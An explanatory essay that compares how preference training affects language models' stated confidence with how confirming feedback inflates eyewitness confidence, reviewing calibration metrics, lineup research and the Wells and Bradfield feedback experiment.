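# Does preference training distort a language model's confidence as confirming feedback distorts an eyewitness's?

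## How confidence and accuracy are compared in witnesses and in language models

In eyewitness identification, someone who saw a crime tries to pick out the culprit, usually from a set of photographs. The witness can also say how sure they are, and that statement may influence a trial long afterwards. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in ordinary prose. Their answers also convey confidence, sometimes with a number but more often just by the lack of a hedge. Jurors can seldom check an identification for themselves, and users can seldom check a chatbot's answer, so both go by how sure the witness or chatbot sounds.

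Confirming feedback, such as a police officer saying "Good, you identified the suspect", makes witnesses more confident in their choice, and it affects mistaken witnesses more than accurate ones. In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards the answers that people prefer, and afterwards the model's stated confidence often exceeds its accuracy. If these are two cases of the same effect, some of the changes that many police forces have already made to their lineups might also be useful for language models.

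Jurors take a witness's confidence into account. Töredi, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?*, describe an experiment by Cutler, Penrod and Stuve with ten factors that bear on whether an identification is right. Only the witness's confidence reliably changed how accurate mock jurors thought the witness was. In the two experiments of *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, a confident witness could lose more credibility than a hesitant one when an error was exposed. But a juror weighing a single identification rarely learns of such an error, and so can rarely make this adjustment.

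Users of language models also rely on how confident an answer sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people in the United States answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal probabilities. Explanations that began "I am not sure" lowered their estimates, and those that began "I am sure" raised them. Longer explanations also raised their estimates but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old by now, but the finding is about how people read the answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside English, with participants relying on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time.

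### The lineup

A photo lineup contains one suspect, who the police think may have committed the crime, and usually five or more fillers, who resemble the suspect and are known by the police to be innocent. The culprit may be absent, since the police may suspect the wrong person. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or reject the lineup by saying that the culprit is not there. Fillers help protect an innocent suspect from a witness who guesses. A witness who picks at random from six photographs will pick the suspect one time in six, and the police will know that any filler pick is an error.

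Most of the evidence on witnesses comes from staged crimes. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) describes the usual design. Participants watch a video of a crime, such as a purse-snatching, and then see a lineup that either includes the culprit (target-present) or replaces the culprit with another similar face (target-absent). They pick someone or reject the lineup, then rate their confidence. The experimenter knows who the culprit is, so can score every decision as right or wrong. Picking the culprit or rejecting a lineup that lacks the culprit is right, and any other decision is an error. The task is close to a multiple-choice question with a "none of the above" option, which is one reason witnesses can be compared with language models.

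### How developers train a model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on example responses so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. Preference training comes next. To find out how preference training affected confidence, researchers compare the finished model with the starting checkpoint, which is the version from just before preference training.

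The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to predict such choices by giving each answer a score. According to Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, the reward model usually starts out as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with its last layer replaced by one that yields a single number. Write R(x, a) for the score of the chosen answer a to prompt x, and R(x, b) for the score of the rejected answer b. Training lowers the average, over all the comparisons, of

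loss = −log σ( R(x, a) − R(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the predicted chance that a person would choose a over b. If the two answers score the same, that chance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 higher, the chance is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones, with the strongest effect where the order is wrong. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the scores only through people's choices, as does anything else that influences those choices.

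In the last step of RLHF, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a separate reward model. Verifiable-reward training also uses reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from a check of the answer, such as whether a sum is correct, and not from human preferences. If confidence inflates under verifiable rewards as well, human approval cannot be the whole explanation.

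### Three ways to read a model's confidence

A witness's confidence is whatever the witness says. For a model there are several candidates, and they need not agree.

One measure of a language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own output. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often take a geometric mean instead. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to one. For short free answers, they gave the question and the proposed answer back to the model, asked whether the answer was true or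 false, and used the probability of "true".

Verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which tells the model to rate how likely the answer is to be correct as a whole number from 0 (almost no chance) to 100 (total certainty) and to output nothing else.

The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) measures confidence in an answer as the share of ten sampled responses that reach that answer, so seven matches give 0.7. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that this resembles the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory of human confidence, in which people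 feel more sure when more of the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

Researchers have not settled which of these measures is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reach opposite conclusions about how verbalised confidence compares with the alternatives, and shows that the ranking can change with the method of evaluation, even when the answers are the same. Verbalised confidence is the natural counterpart to a witness's stated confidence, since users can read it. Researchers can also use token probabilities to measure a model's confidence without relying on its statements about itself, but courts and psychologists have no equivalent measure for witnesses.

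### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good in two separate respects, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given as "80% sure" are right. Discrimination is how much higher confidence is for right answers than for wrong ones, whatever its overall level. Psychologists often call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity.

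Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It gives "90% sure" for 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and "50% sure" for the rest. The "90% sure" answers then include 56 right and 9 wrong, so 56/65, or 86%, are correct. The "50% sure" answers include 14 right and 21 wrong, so 40% are correct. The model is overconfident at both levels, but only slightly at "90% sure".

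Expected calibration error (ECE) puts this into one figure. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = 0.65 × |0.90 − 0.862| + 0.35 × |0.50 − 0.40| = 0.025 + 0.035 = 0.06.

A figure of zero would be perfect. Underconfidence raises it as much as overconfidence does, and it depends somewhat on how one draws the groups.

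The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 56 × 21 = 1,176 pairs, the two tie in 798, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 126. Counting half the ties gives an AUROC of (1,176 + 399) / 2,100 = 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no discrimination and 1 would mean perfect discrimination. The treatment of ties matters when a model uses only a few round numbers. With no credit for ties, the same data would score 0.56.

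In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who judged the same answers from the models' default explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60, so much of the information in those probabilities did not reach them.

If every stated confidence rises by ten points, so that "90% sure" becomes "100% sure" and "50%" becomes "60%", ECE climbs from 0.06 to 0.16. The AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order of the answers has not changed, and a user who learned to subtract ten points would recover the original confidence levels. If wrong answers instead gain more confidence than right ones, so that the model says "90% sure" for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, ECE rises to 0.12 and the AUROC drops to 0.65. Users can't correct for this by adjusting the numbers, because some wrong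 answers that used to have lower stated confidence now match right ones.

| State of the example | Accuracy at the highest stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 86% at "90% sure" | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Every statement ten points higher | 86% at "100% sure" | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Wrong answers raised more than right ones | 78% at "90% sure" | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
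| "70% sure" for every answer | 70% at "70% sure" | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Raising every confidence rating by the same amount preserves discrimination only while there is room on the scale. If all the answers start at 50% or higher and each gains fifty points, with a ceiling at 100%, they all end up at 100% and the AUROC is 0.5.

The bottom row of the table shows why ECE should never be used alone. A model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to doubt. The Brier score also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. If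 an answer has probability q of being right and one reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = q.

None of this is hard to compute, but developers seldom publish it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) looked through the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included some. The review was meant as an illustration, but the lack of published figures explains why so much of the evidence on models comes from outside researchers and from older or smaller systems.

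### How a correlation misled witness research

Psychologists who studied witnesses in the 1970s and 1980s used another measure, the point-biserial correlation. They coded each identification as 0 or 1 for accuracy and correlated this score with the witness's confidence rating. The values mostly fell between 0 and .20, which seemed to show almost no relation. A 1995 meta-analysis by Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler raised the estimate to .41 for "choosers", the witnesses who picked someone, but later authors still cited the meta-analysis as proof of a weak relation. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Georgia cited a "scientifically-documented lack of correlation" when it advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty.

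Juslin, Olsson and Winman argued in 1996 that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when calibration is perfect. Suppose 100 witnesses say they are 60% sure and 60 of them are right, while another 100 say they are 80% sure and 80 of them are right. Calibration is perfect, but the correlation is .22. If half the witnesses had instead said 0% and all been wrong, and the other half had said 100% and all been right, calibration would still be perfect but the correlation would be 1. For perfectly calibrated witnesses, the correlation equals the standard deviation of their confidence divided by the standard deviation of their accuracy, so it depends heavily on how widely their confidence ratings vary. Olsson and Juslin's meta-analysis in *Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses* (2002) found only a weak association between correlation and calibration.

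Steyvers and Peters class the correlation between confidence and accuracy among the measures of discrimination, and the 60%-and-80% witnesses do discriminate poorly, with an AUROC of 0.62. The mistake was to treat the correlation as telling jurors how likely a witness is to be right, given how sure the witness claims to be. Wixted and Wells show the difference with 30 invented witnesses who each pick someone from a lineup and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The correlation is .36, yet the witnesses who gave a 5 are right 80% of the time and those who gave a 1 only 33%.

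In the late 1990s researchers therefore began to plot accuracy at each level of confidence, on a graph called a calibration curve. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, the correlations between confidence and accuracy were .32 and .36, about as weak as the older ones. But the curve showed that witnesses who picked someone from the lineup were right 27% of the time when they were 0–20% sure and 85% of the time when they were 90–100% sure.

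That still left the most confident witnesses looking overconfident, and Wixted and Wells argue that even this curve is the wrong one for a court because it counts filler picks as errors. Picking a filler is an error by the witness, but fillers are not prosecuted, so jurors only hear from witnesses who picked the suspect. A newer method, the confidence-accuracy characteristic that Laura Mickes introduced in 2015, therefore leaves filler picks out. At each level of confidence, it divides the number of guilty-suspect picks by the number of all suspect picks, guilty and innocent. Where a study has no designated innocent suspect, researchers estimate the number of innocent-suspect picks by dividing the number of filler picks from target-absent lineups by the number of people in the lineup.

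Counting only suspect identifications, rather than all picks, can greatly raise measured accuracy. Suppose that with eight-person lineups 80 highly confident witnesses pick the culprit and another 80 pick someone from a target-absent lineup. The calibration curve counts all 160 picks and shows 50% accuracy. Only about 10 of the 80 mistaken picks would have fallen on an innocent suspect, so accuracy for suspects is 80/90, or 89%. Suspect accuracy also has a higher floor. With equal numbers of target-present and target-absent lineups, suspect identifications made by pure guessing are right half the time. A witness who says "10% sure" therefore cannot match that figure, so a graph of suspect accuracy against confidence should not be read as a test of calibration.

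Language models have no equivalent of lineup fillers, whom investigators know to be innocent. Nothing marks a model's wrong answer as an error to discard before anyone relies on it, so every mistake can reach the user. A model's calibration should therefore be compared with a witness calibration curve that counts all errors, including identifications of fillers. The accuracy of about 97% that Wixted and Wells report for highly confident suspect identifications excludes those filler errors, so it is not directly comparable to a model's accuracy at "97% sure".

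## How well a witness's first statement of confidence predicts accuracy

Confirming feedback can make a witness's confidence less informative only if that confidence was informative beforehand. Wixted and Wells argue that it usually is. They find that confidence and accuracy are strongly linked on a first test of memory, before anyone has had a chance to influence the witness, and that witnesses who pick the suspect with high confidence on that test are rarely wrong. Wixted and Wells had long been opponents, and Loftus and Greenspan (2017), in *If I’m Certain, Is It True?*, a comment on the synthesis, remark that the collaboration would surprise many in the field.

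The claim covers only what Wixted and Wells call pristine conditions: the lineup contains only one suspect, the suspect doesn't stand out, the witness is told beforehand that the culprit may not be present, the officer running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is, and the witness says how confident they are when they make the identification. A witness who is unsure at the first lineup is error-prone no matter how the police ran it, but a confident witness is trustworthy only if the procedure was sound. Wixted and Wells argue that courts should ignore any later statement of confidence, including one made at trial.

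Wixted and Wells explain the link between confidence and accuracy with signal-detection theory, a standard model of recognition memory. Each face in the lineup feels familiar to the witness to some degree, and the culprit's face usually feels more familiar than an innocent person's. The witness picks someone if the feeling passes a threshold, and claims high confidence if it passes a higher one. In their worked example, 37% of lineups with the culprit end in a correct high-confidence pick, and 2% of lineups without the culprit end in a mistaken high-confidence pick. For low-confidence picks, the figures are 13% and 9%. With equal numbers of both kinds of lineup, high-confidence picks are right 37 times out of 39, or 95%, and low-confidence picks 13 times out of 22, or 59%.

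The link between confidence and accuracy follows from the theory only if familiarity is the witness's sole basis for confidence. A witness who overhears that someone else picked the same person, for example, has a second reason to feel sure.

### Results from staged crimes

Wixted and Wells looked for experiments in which adults tried to recognise a face in a lineup and rated their confidence within five minutes of the identification. The lineups also had to be fair, meaning that in lineups without the culprit, the experimenters chose the culprit's replacement by the same rule as the other fillers. They found 20 studies, which they describe as a large and representative but not exhaustive sample.

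Fifteen of the experiments used a 100-point confidence scale, so Wixted and Wells could average their results. Witnesses who picked a suspect and were 90–100% sure were right 97.1% of the time (94.2% to 99.7% across experiments). Those who were 0–20% sure were right 63.7% of the time (37.5% to 83.3%). Guessing would give about 50%, so the least confident witnesses did only a little better than chance.

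For most of the studies, Wixted and Wells had to estimate the number of innocent-suspect picks from the number of filler picks. In any one study, this could make witnesses look more accurate than they were, because the culprit's replacement might happen to look more like the culprit than the average filler does. These errors should roughly cancel out over many studies, so Wixted and Wells put little weight on single results.

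When filler picks are also counted as errors, as a comparison with language models requires, witnesses in the same 15 experiments were on average almost perfectly calibrated. A few of the experiments, such as Brewer and Wells's, did find overconfidence at the top of the scale.

### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows who is guilty

Police don't know whether the suspect in a real lineup is the culprit, so researchers estimate how many innocent suspects witnesses picked from how often they picked fillers. Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*, did this for 348 photo lineups that the robbery division of the Houston Police Department ran in 2013. Each lineup showed five fillers and one suspect, who was a stranger to the witness. The officers running the lineups did not know which photograph showed the suspect.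 Witnesses picked the suspect 114 times, a filler 104 times and nobody 130 times. Those who picked someone rated their confidence as high, medium or low.

Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. In a fair six-person lineup, a guess is five times as likely to fall on a filler as on the suspect, so about 17/5 = 3.4 of the suspect picks were probably guesses too. Even if all of those guesses fell on innocent suspects, 95% of the 72 suspect picks were right.

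Wixted and colleagues set this out more exactly. Suppose that half the lineups contain the culprit, so that there are n = 174 of each kind. A share p of witnesses recognise the culprit when the culprit is there, and the others guess with probability g. The expected numbers of suspect picks (S) and filler picks (F) are then

S = n·[p + (1 − p)·g/6] + n·g/6

F = n·(1 − p)·5g/6 + n·5g/6.

The last term in each equation covers the lineups without the culprit. Substituting S = 114 and F = 104 gives p = 0.54 and g = 0.49. The last term of the first equation, the number of innocent suspects picked, is then 14.2, so about 88% of the suspect picks were right. The same calculation for each level of confidence gives 97% for high, 87% for medium and 64% for low. These estimates are very close to the laboratory figures.

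The researchers had assumed for convenience that half the suspects were guilty, so they also fitted a signal-detection model, which can estimate that share from the data. They first tested the model on an experiment with 908 people in parks and shopping malls, for which they knew the right answers. Police data cannot separate lineups that contain the culprit from those that don't, so the researchers merged the two kinds in the experimental data as well. The model still gave the correct accuracy at each level of confidence, along with the correct share of lineups containing the culprit. For Houston, it estimated that share at only 35%, and it still estimated that high-confidence identifications were accurate.

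Both methods depend on the lineups being fair. The researchers tested this by giving 49 mock witnesses, who had not seen the crimes, a description of the suspect and asking them to find the suspect in a sample of 30 lineups. They picked the suspect 18% of the time, and chance alone would give 17%. But this test can miss unfairness when a suspect resembles the culprit in ways that no description mentions. If Houston's suspects had drawn a third of all guesses instead of a sixth, the 17 filler picks would imply 8.5 guesses that fell on suspects, and the rough estimate of 95% would fall to 88%. This concern has some basis, because mock witnesses did find unfair lineups in another part of the Houston study, where the officer knew who the suspect was but not which photograph the witness was looking at.

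Evidence that doesn't depend on the fillers provides some support. Investigators reported independent evidence of guilt in 85% of the cases where the witness picked the suspect, and in 52% of those where the witness picked nobody. The share also rose with the witness's confidence, though that trend was not quite statistically significant.

A smaller field study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, had similar results. Wixted and Wells report that witnesses there made 26 immediate and completely certain picks from lineups of strangers. Of these, 25 were of the suspect, compared with about four expected from guessing.

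### How often the suspect is guilty

The 97.1% figure applies when about half the suspects are guilty, as in most of the experiments. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) give the fullest statement of the critics' case in *Convicting with confidence?* They warn that confidence is a less reliable guide to accuracy when the suspect is more likely to be innocent. Wixted and Wells had already accepted this point and worked through an example.

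At 97.1% accuracy, highly confident witnesses make about 33.5 correct identifications for every mistaken one (97.1/2.9). Because the odds of guilt were even before the lineup, a witness is also 33.5 times as likely to make a highly confident identification of a guilty suspect as of an innocent one. If only one suspect in four is guilty, the odds of guilt before the lineup are 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 33.5 gives about 11.2 to 1, or 92% accuracy. Accuracy falls because more of the suspects are innocent, even though witnesses are just as good at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

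| Share of lineups with a guilty suspect | Accuracy at 90–100% confidence | Accuracy at 0–20% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.1% | 63.7% |
| 35% (the Houston estimate) | 94.7% | 48.6% |
| 25% | 91.8% | 36.9% |
| 10% | 78.8% | 16.3% |

Police can influence this share, because they decide how much evidence they need before putting someone in a lineup. In a US survey that Wixted and Wells cite, more than a third of investigators thought they needed none. Police had no prior evidence against the suspect in 40% of 306 Northern California lineups that led to an identification.

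Plea bargains change the odds of guilt again before a jury hears the case. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 highly confident identifications, of which 200 are mistaken. If all 200 innocent people go to trial and 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty, 294 guilty defendants remain, and only about 60% of the people on trial are guilty. That is close to a worst case, and under other assumptions, which they think may suit eyewitness cases better, 96% of the people on trial are guilty.

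The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model that is well calibrated on one set of questions will look overconfident on a harder set, even if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones just as well. A rise in overconfidence after training is therefore informative only if the questions stay the same and the model's accuracy on them doesn't fall.

### Unfair lineups

An unfair lineup makes a confident identification less reliable. Wixted and Wells reanalysed two experiments that compared fair and unfair lineups. In one, by Wetmore and colleagues, suspect identifications made with the highest confidence were 100% accurate when the lineup was fair and 80% accurate when the innocent suspect stood out from the fillers.

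In the second study, by Colloff, Wade and Strange, participants watched a video of a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. If every lineup member had the feature, or if the experimenters covered it on all of them, high-confidence picks of the suspect were right about 86% of the time. If only the suspect had it, accuracy fell to about 66%. Even 86% is well below the usual laboratory result, and Wixted and Wells could find no obvious reason for the difference.

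A stronger resemblance between an innocent suspect and the culprit reduces the accuracy of confident identifications by a comparable amount, even when the rest of the lineup is ordinary fillers. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted made an innocent "suspect" by altering the hair colour, skin tone, nose and face shape in a photograph of the culprit. Highly confident witnesses were then right only about 70% of the time.

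An unfair lineup makes confidence a worse guide to accuracy in two ways. More of the mistaken picks fall on the innocent suspect, so more misidentifications of that suspect end up in the high-confidence group. Witnesses also seem to judge a face partly by how much better it fits their memory than the other faces do, so poor fillers make the suspect feel like a stronger match. Charman, Wells and Joy found that adding fillers who looked nothing like the culprit made witnesses more confident when they picked an innocent person who resembled the culprit. Witnesses can't notice this effect because the extra confidence feels the same as any other.

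Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by a serial rapist who closely resembled him. Police suspected McAlister because of a composite sketch that the victim had helped to make. A suspect found through a sketch will tend to look like the culprit even if innocent, while fillers who match only a verbal description will not. Wixted and Wells therefore recommend choosing fillers who also resemble the sketch, and they give the same advice for suspects found through surveillance images.

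### Poor views and poor recognisers

An average of 97.1% could conceal groups of witnesses who do much worse, such as those who saw the culprit briefly or from far away. Wixted and Wells think that witnesses mostly allow for a poor view by being less confident. A weak memory seldom produces a strong feeling of recognition, so fewer of these witnesses reach high confidence, but those who do may be as accurate as equally confident witnesses who had a better view.

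Palmer and colleagues let people see a stranger for either 5 or 90 seconds, then tested some immediately and others after a week. Overall accuracy was lower after the shorter view and after the delay, but highly confident witnesses were equally accurate in every condition. Other researchers found similar results with delays of up to nine months, with a weapon in view, and with culprits of a different race from the witness.

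Some studies have found exceptions. When Lampinen and colleagues varied distance, high-confidence judgments were less than 90% accurate at every distance and about 70% accurate at the longest. Their participants judged 16 faces one at a time, a task quite unlike a lineup, so the result may not apply to lineups. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025) tested children and adults with immersive video, varied how long they saw the culprit, and found that high confidence did not predict accuracy. This contradicts the findings of Palmer and colleagues. The more realistic video is a reason to take the result seriously, though one experiment can't outweigh the larger body of earlier work.

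How well confidence predicts accuracy also depends on the witness. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% sure. Children under 11 tend to be overconfident in their mistaken identifications, and confidence is less informative for witnesses aged 40 or over. Witnesses can presumably adjust their confidence for bad light more easily than for a lifelong weakness with faces that they may not know they have.

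### Whether real cases meet the conditions

Critics doubt that police lineups often resemble those in the laboratory, though few dispute the laboratory results. Loftus and Greenspan looked at a survey of 619 US police agencies from late 2011. About 84% of agencies told witnesses that the culprit might not be in the lineup, and 69% allowed only one suspect per lineup. Police recorded witness confidence for 76% of identifications, but only about 31% of photo lineups were double-blind. Since a pristine lineup must meet all five conditions, the pristine share can hardly have exceeded 31%. The survey is now 15 years old, and by 2017 eight states had passed laws requiring double-blind lineups. Loftus and Greenspan also ask how a court should treat a lineup that meets only two or three of the conditions, which the synthesis does not answer.

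Even a perfectly run lineup can come after a witness's memory has been contaminated. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a customer. The clerk sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a similar attack, decides he is the attacker, and later picks him from a police lineup with high confidence. This counts as the clerk's first identification, but the clerk may be recognizing the man from the newspaper. Berkowitz and colleagues also examined 703 wrongful convictions that involved mistaken witnesses. In 46% of them, the innocent person first came under suspicion because of what a witness remembered, such as a description or a chance sighting in the street. Some of these witnesses had therefore settled on the wrong person before any lineup.

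Two earlier commentaries, *Reasons to doubt the reliability of eyewitness memory* (Wade, Nash and Lindsay, 2018) and *Rethinking the Confident Eyewitness* (Berkowitz and Frenda, 2018), had raised similar doubts. Wixted, Mickes and Fisher (2018) replied, in *In the DNA Exoneration Cases, Eyewitness Memory was Not the Problem*, that poor conditions don't automatically make a witness unreliable. Researchers have shown that some of these conditions, such as unfair lineups, do serious harm, but have not tested many others. Wixted and colleagues also said that the critics had no direct evidence that confident first identifications are often wrong in real cases.

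Wixted and colleagues drew their own evidence from convictions that DNA tests later overturned. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett had collected the trial records of 161 such cases with a mistaken witness. According to the reply, 91 of the records gave some indication of the witness's confidence at the first test, and in all 91 the witness had either been unsure or not picked the defendant. On this account, the police and courts ignored early reasons to doubt the identifications.

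Garrett, who co-wrote *Convicting with confidence?*, rejects this reading. Witnesses testified in only 34 of the 161 cases that they had been unsure at first. In 64 they had initially picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15 they said they had never seen the culprit's face. These groups overlap and together cover 91 cases. For the other 70, nobody knows how sure the witness was. Police had recorded the whole identification procedure in just four of the 161 cases, so nearly all the other evidence comes from what witnesses remembered at trial, after others had had time to influence them.

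These records are weak evidence for either side. Feedback tends to make witnesses remember being more confident than they were, so those who still admitted to early doubts probably had them. But lawyers had more reason to bring up a filler pick than an ordinary confident identification, so the 70 cases where the record is silent may include many confident identifications. A collection of wrongful convictions also leaves out all the confident witnesses who were right, so it can't show how often confident witnesses are wrong.

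Researchers have sometimes argued about tone as much as evidence. Berkowitz and colleagues accuse their opponents of telling courts that "confidence trumps all", and quote testimony that Wixted gave in a 2019 criminal trial in New York. Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2021), in *Doing right by the eyewitness evidence*, deny holding that view and say the critics took their words out of context.

### Work since 2023

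Recent research has mostly supported the link between initial confidence and accuracy, both in the field and in the laboratory. Quigley-McBride and Wells (2023), in *Eyewitness confidence and decision time reflect identification accuracy in actual police lineups*, found that both confidence and speed helped predict accuracy in real lineups that police had run according to researchers' recommendations. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, compared the Houston results with a newer laboratory study that copied the main features of the Houston method. The laboratory study, where errors can be counted directly, led to similar conclusions. Their new analyses of the Houston data also weigh against the concern that unfair lineups had distorted the original estimates, although these analyses, like those estimates, depend on a model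 of memory.

A witness's confidence also predicts accuracy under the Dutch lineup procedure, although Dutch guidelines advise police against collecting confidence statements. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* (2023) found this relationship in one new experiment and two older ones that followed Dutch practice.

Other studies suggest that confidence shouldn't be used alone. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* (2025) found that correct identifications were faster than mistaken ones, and recommended judging a witness by confidence and speed together. The difference in speed was much larger for lineups than for showups, in which police present the suspect alone. Confidence has also often been a weaker guide in showups, but most of that research used photographs. *Predicting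 accuracy in eyewitness showups* (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 229 people that presented the suspect in person, as police do. Identifications were more likely to be right when they were both fast and highly confident.

The two sides now agree that low confidence at the first lineup is a warning that the identification may be wrong, and that confidence in the courtroom is a very poor guide to accuracy. They still disagree about how far a court can trust a confident first identification when it can't be sure that the lineup was fair or that the witness's memory was uncontaminated. The field studies make it hard to argue that the link between confidence and accuracy exists only in laboratories, but they can't establish a figure like 97% for real cases, because every such estimate relies on assumptions about the fillers and about how many of the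 suspects were guilty.

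## What confirming feedback does to a witness's confidence

In 1984 a man raped Jennifer Thompson in her home in Burlington, North Carolina. Soon afterwards, police showed her photographs of several suspects, with no fillers among them. Wixted and Wells recount that she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then picked Ronald Cotton, saying "I think this is the guy". By the trial in 1985 she was certain, and the jury convicted Cotton largely because of her testimony. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. The rapist was Bobby Poole, whom the police had never shown her in a lineup.

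Before the trial, detectives told Thompson more than once that she had picked the man they suspected. When she asked after the photo lineup whether she had done OK, they answered, "You did great, Ms. Thompson" (Gavett, 2011, *Eyewitness Accounts Still Prove Problematic in the Criminal Justice System*, based on Brandon Garrett's research). Cotton was the only person from the photographs who also appeared in the live lineup that followed. There she said, "This looks the most like him" (Gronlund and Benjamin, 2018, *The new science of eyewitness memory*). The detectives told her he was the same man she had picked from the photographs, and she later recalled "a huge amount of relief" (Frontline interview, *Jennifer Thompson*). At a second trial in 1987 she saw Poole in the courtroom, and it never occurred to her that she had identified the wrong person. In 2000 she wrote in the *New York Times*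 that she had been "completely confident" when she looked at the photographs.

Her first statement was more mixed than it is usually described as being. Gronlund and Benjamin report that she began with "Yeah. This is the one". Gavett adds that she said "Positive" when a detective asked if she was sure. But that question invited a yes, and nobody asked her how sure she was.

One case also can't show how much the detectives' praise mattered. Thompson may have become more confident because Cotton's face was already familiar by the second lineup, or because she had to prepare to testify. *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022) describes an experiment in which mistaken witnesses became more confident just from preparing for cross-examination. In another, students who had seen a staged classroom interruption became more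 confident in answers they had to repeat, but no more accurate. To isolate the effect of praise, researchers need to compare witnesses who differ only in what they hear after the identification.

### The experiment by Wells and Bradfield

Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield published such an experiment in 1998. They showed 352 people security footage of a gunman entering a Target store, then asked them to pick him out from five photographs. None of the photographs showed him, so every pick was wrong. They then randomly assigned the witnesses to three groups. One group heard "Good. You identified the actual suspect." Another received disconfirming feedback, that the suspect was a different member of the lineup. The third heard nothing about their choice.

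Soon afterward, all the witnesses answered questions like those lawyers ask at trial. Those who had received confirming feedback remembered being more certain of their choice than those who had heard nothing, and those who had received disconfirming feedback remembered being less certain. Confirming feedback also led witnesses to say that they had a better view of the gunman and paid closer attention to his face, and it made them more willing to testify. All the witnesses had seen the same footage and photographs, so only the feedback could explain these differences.

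The question about certainty referred to the moment of the identification, not to the present. This matters because a witness can have good reason to feel surer after learning that the person they picked is the suspect. Suppose 100 witnesses each pick someone from a fair six-person lineup. Each is 40% sure, and 40 of them are right. All 40 correct picks are of the suspect. Of the 60 mistaken picks, at most one in six, or 10, are of an innocent suspect, and the rest are of fillers. So at least 40 out of 50, or 80%, of the witnesses who picked the suspect are right. A witness who was 40% sure and hears "you identified the suspect" can reasonably become 80% sure, because the remark rules out a filler.

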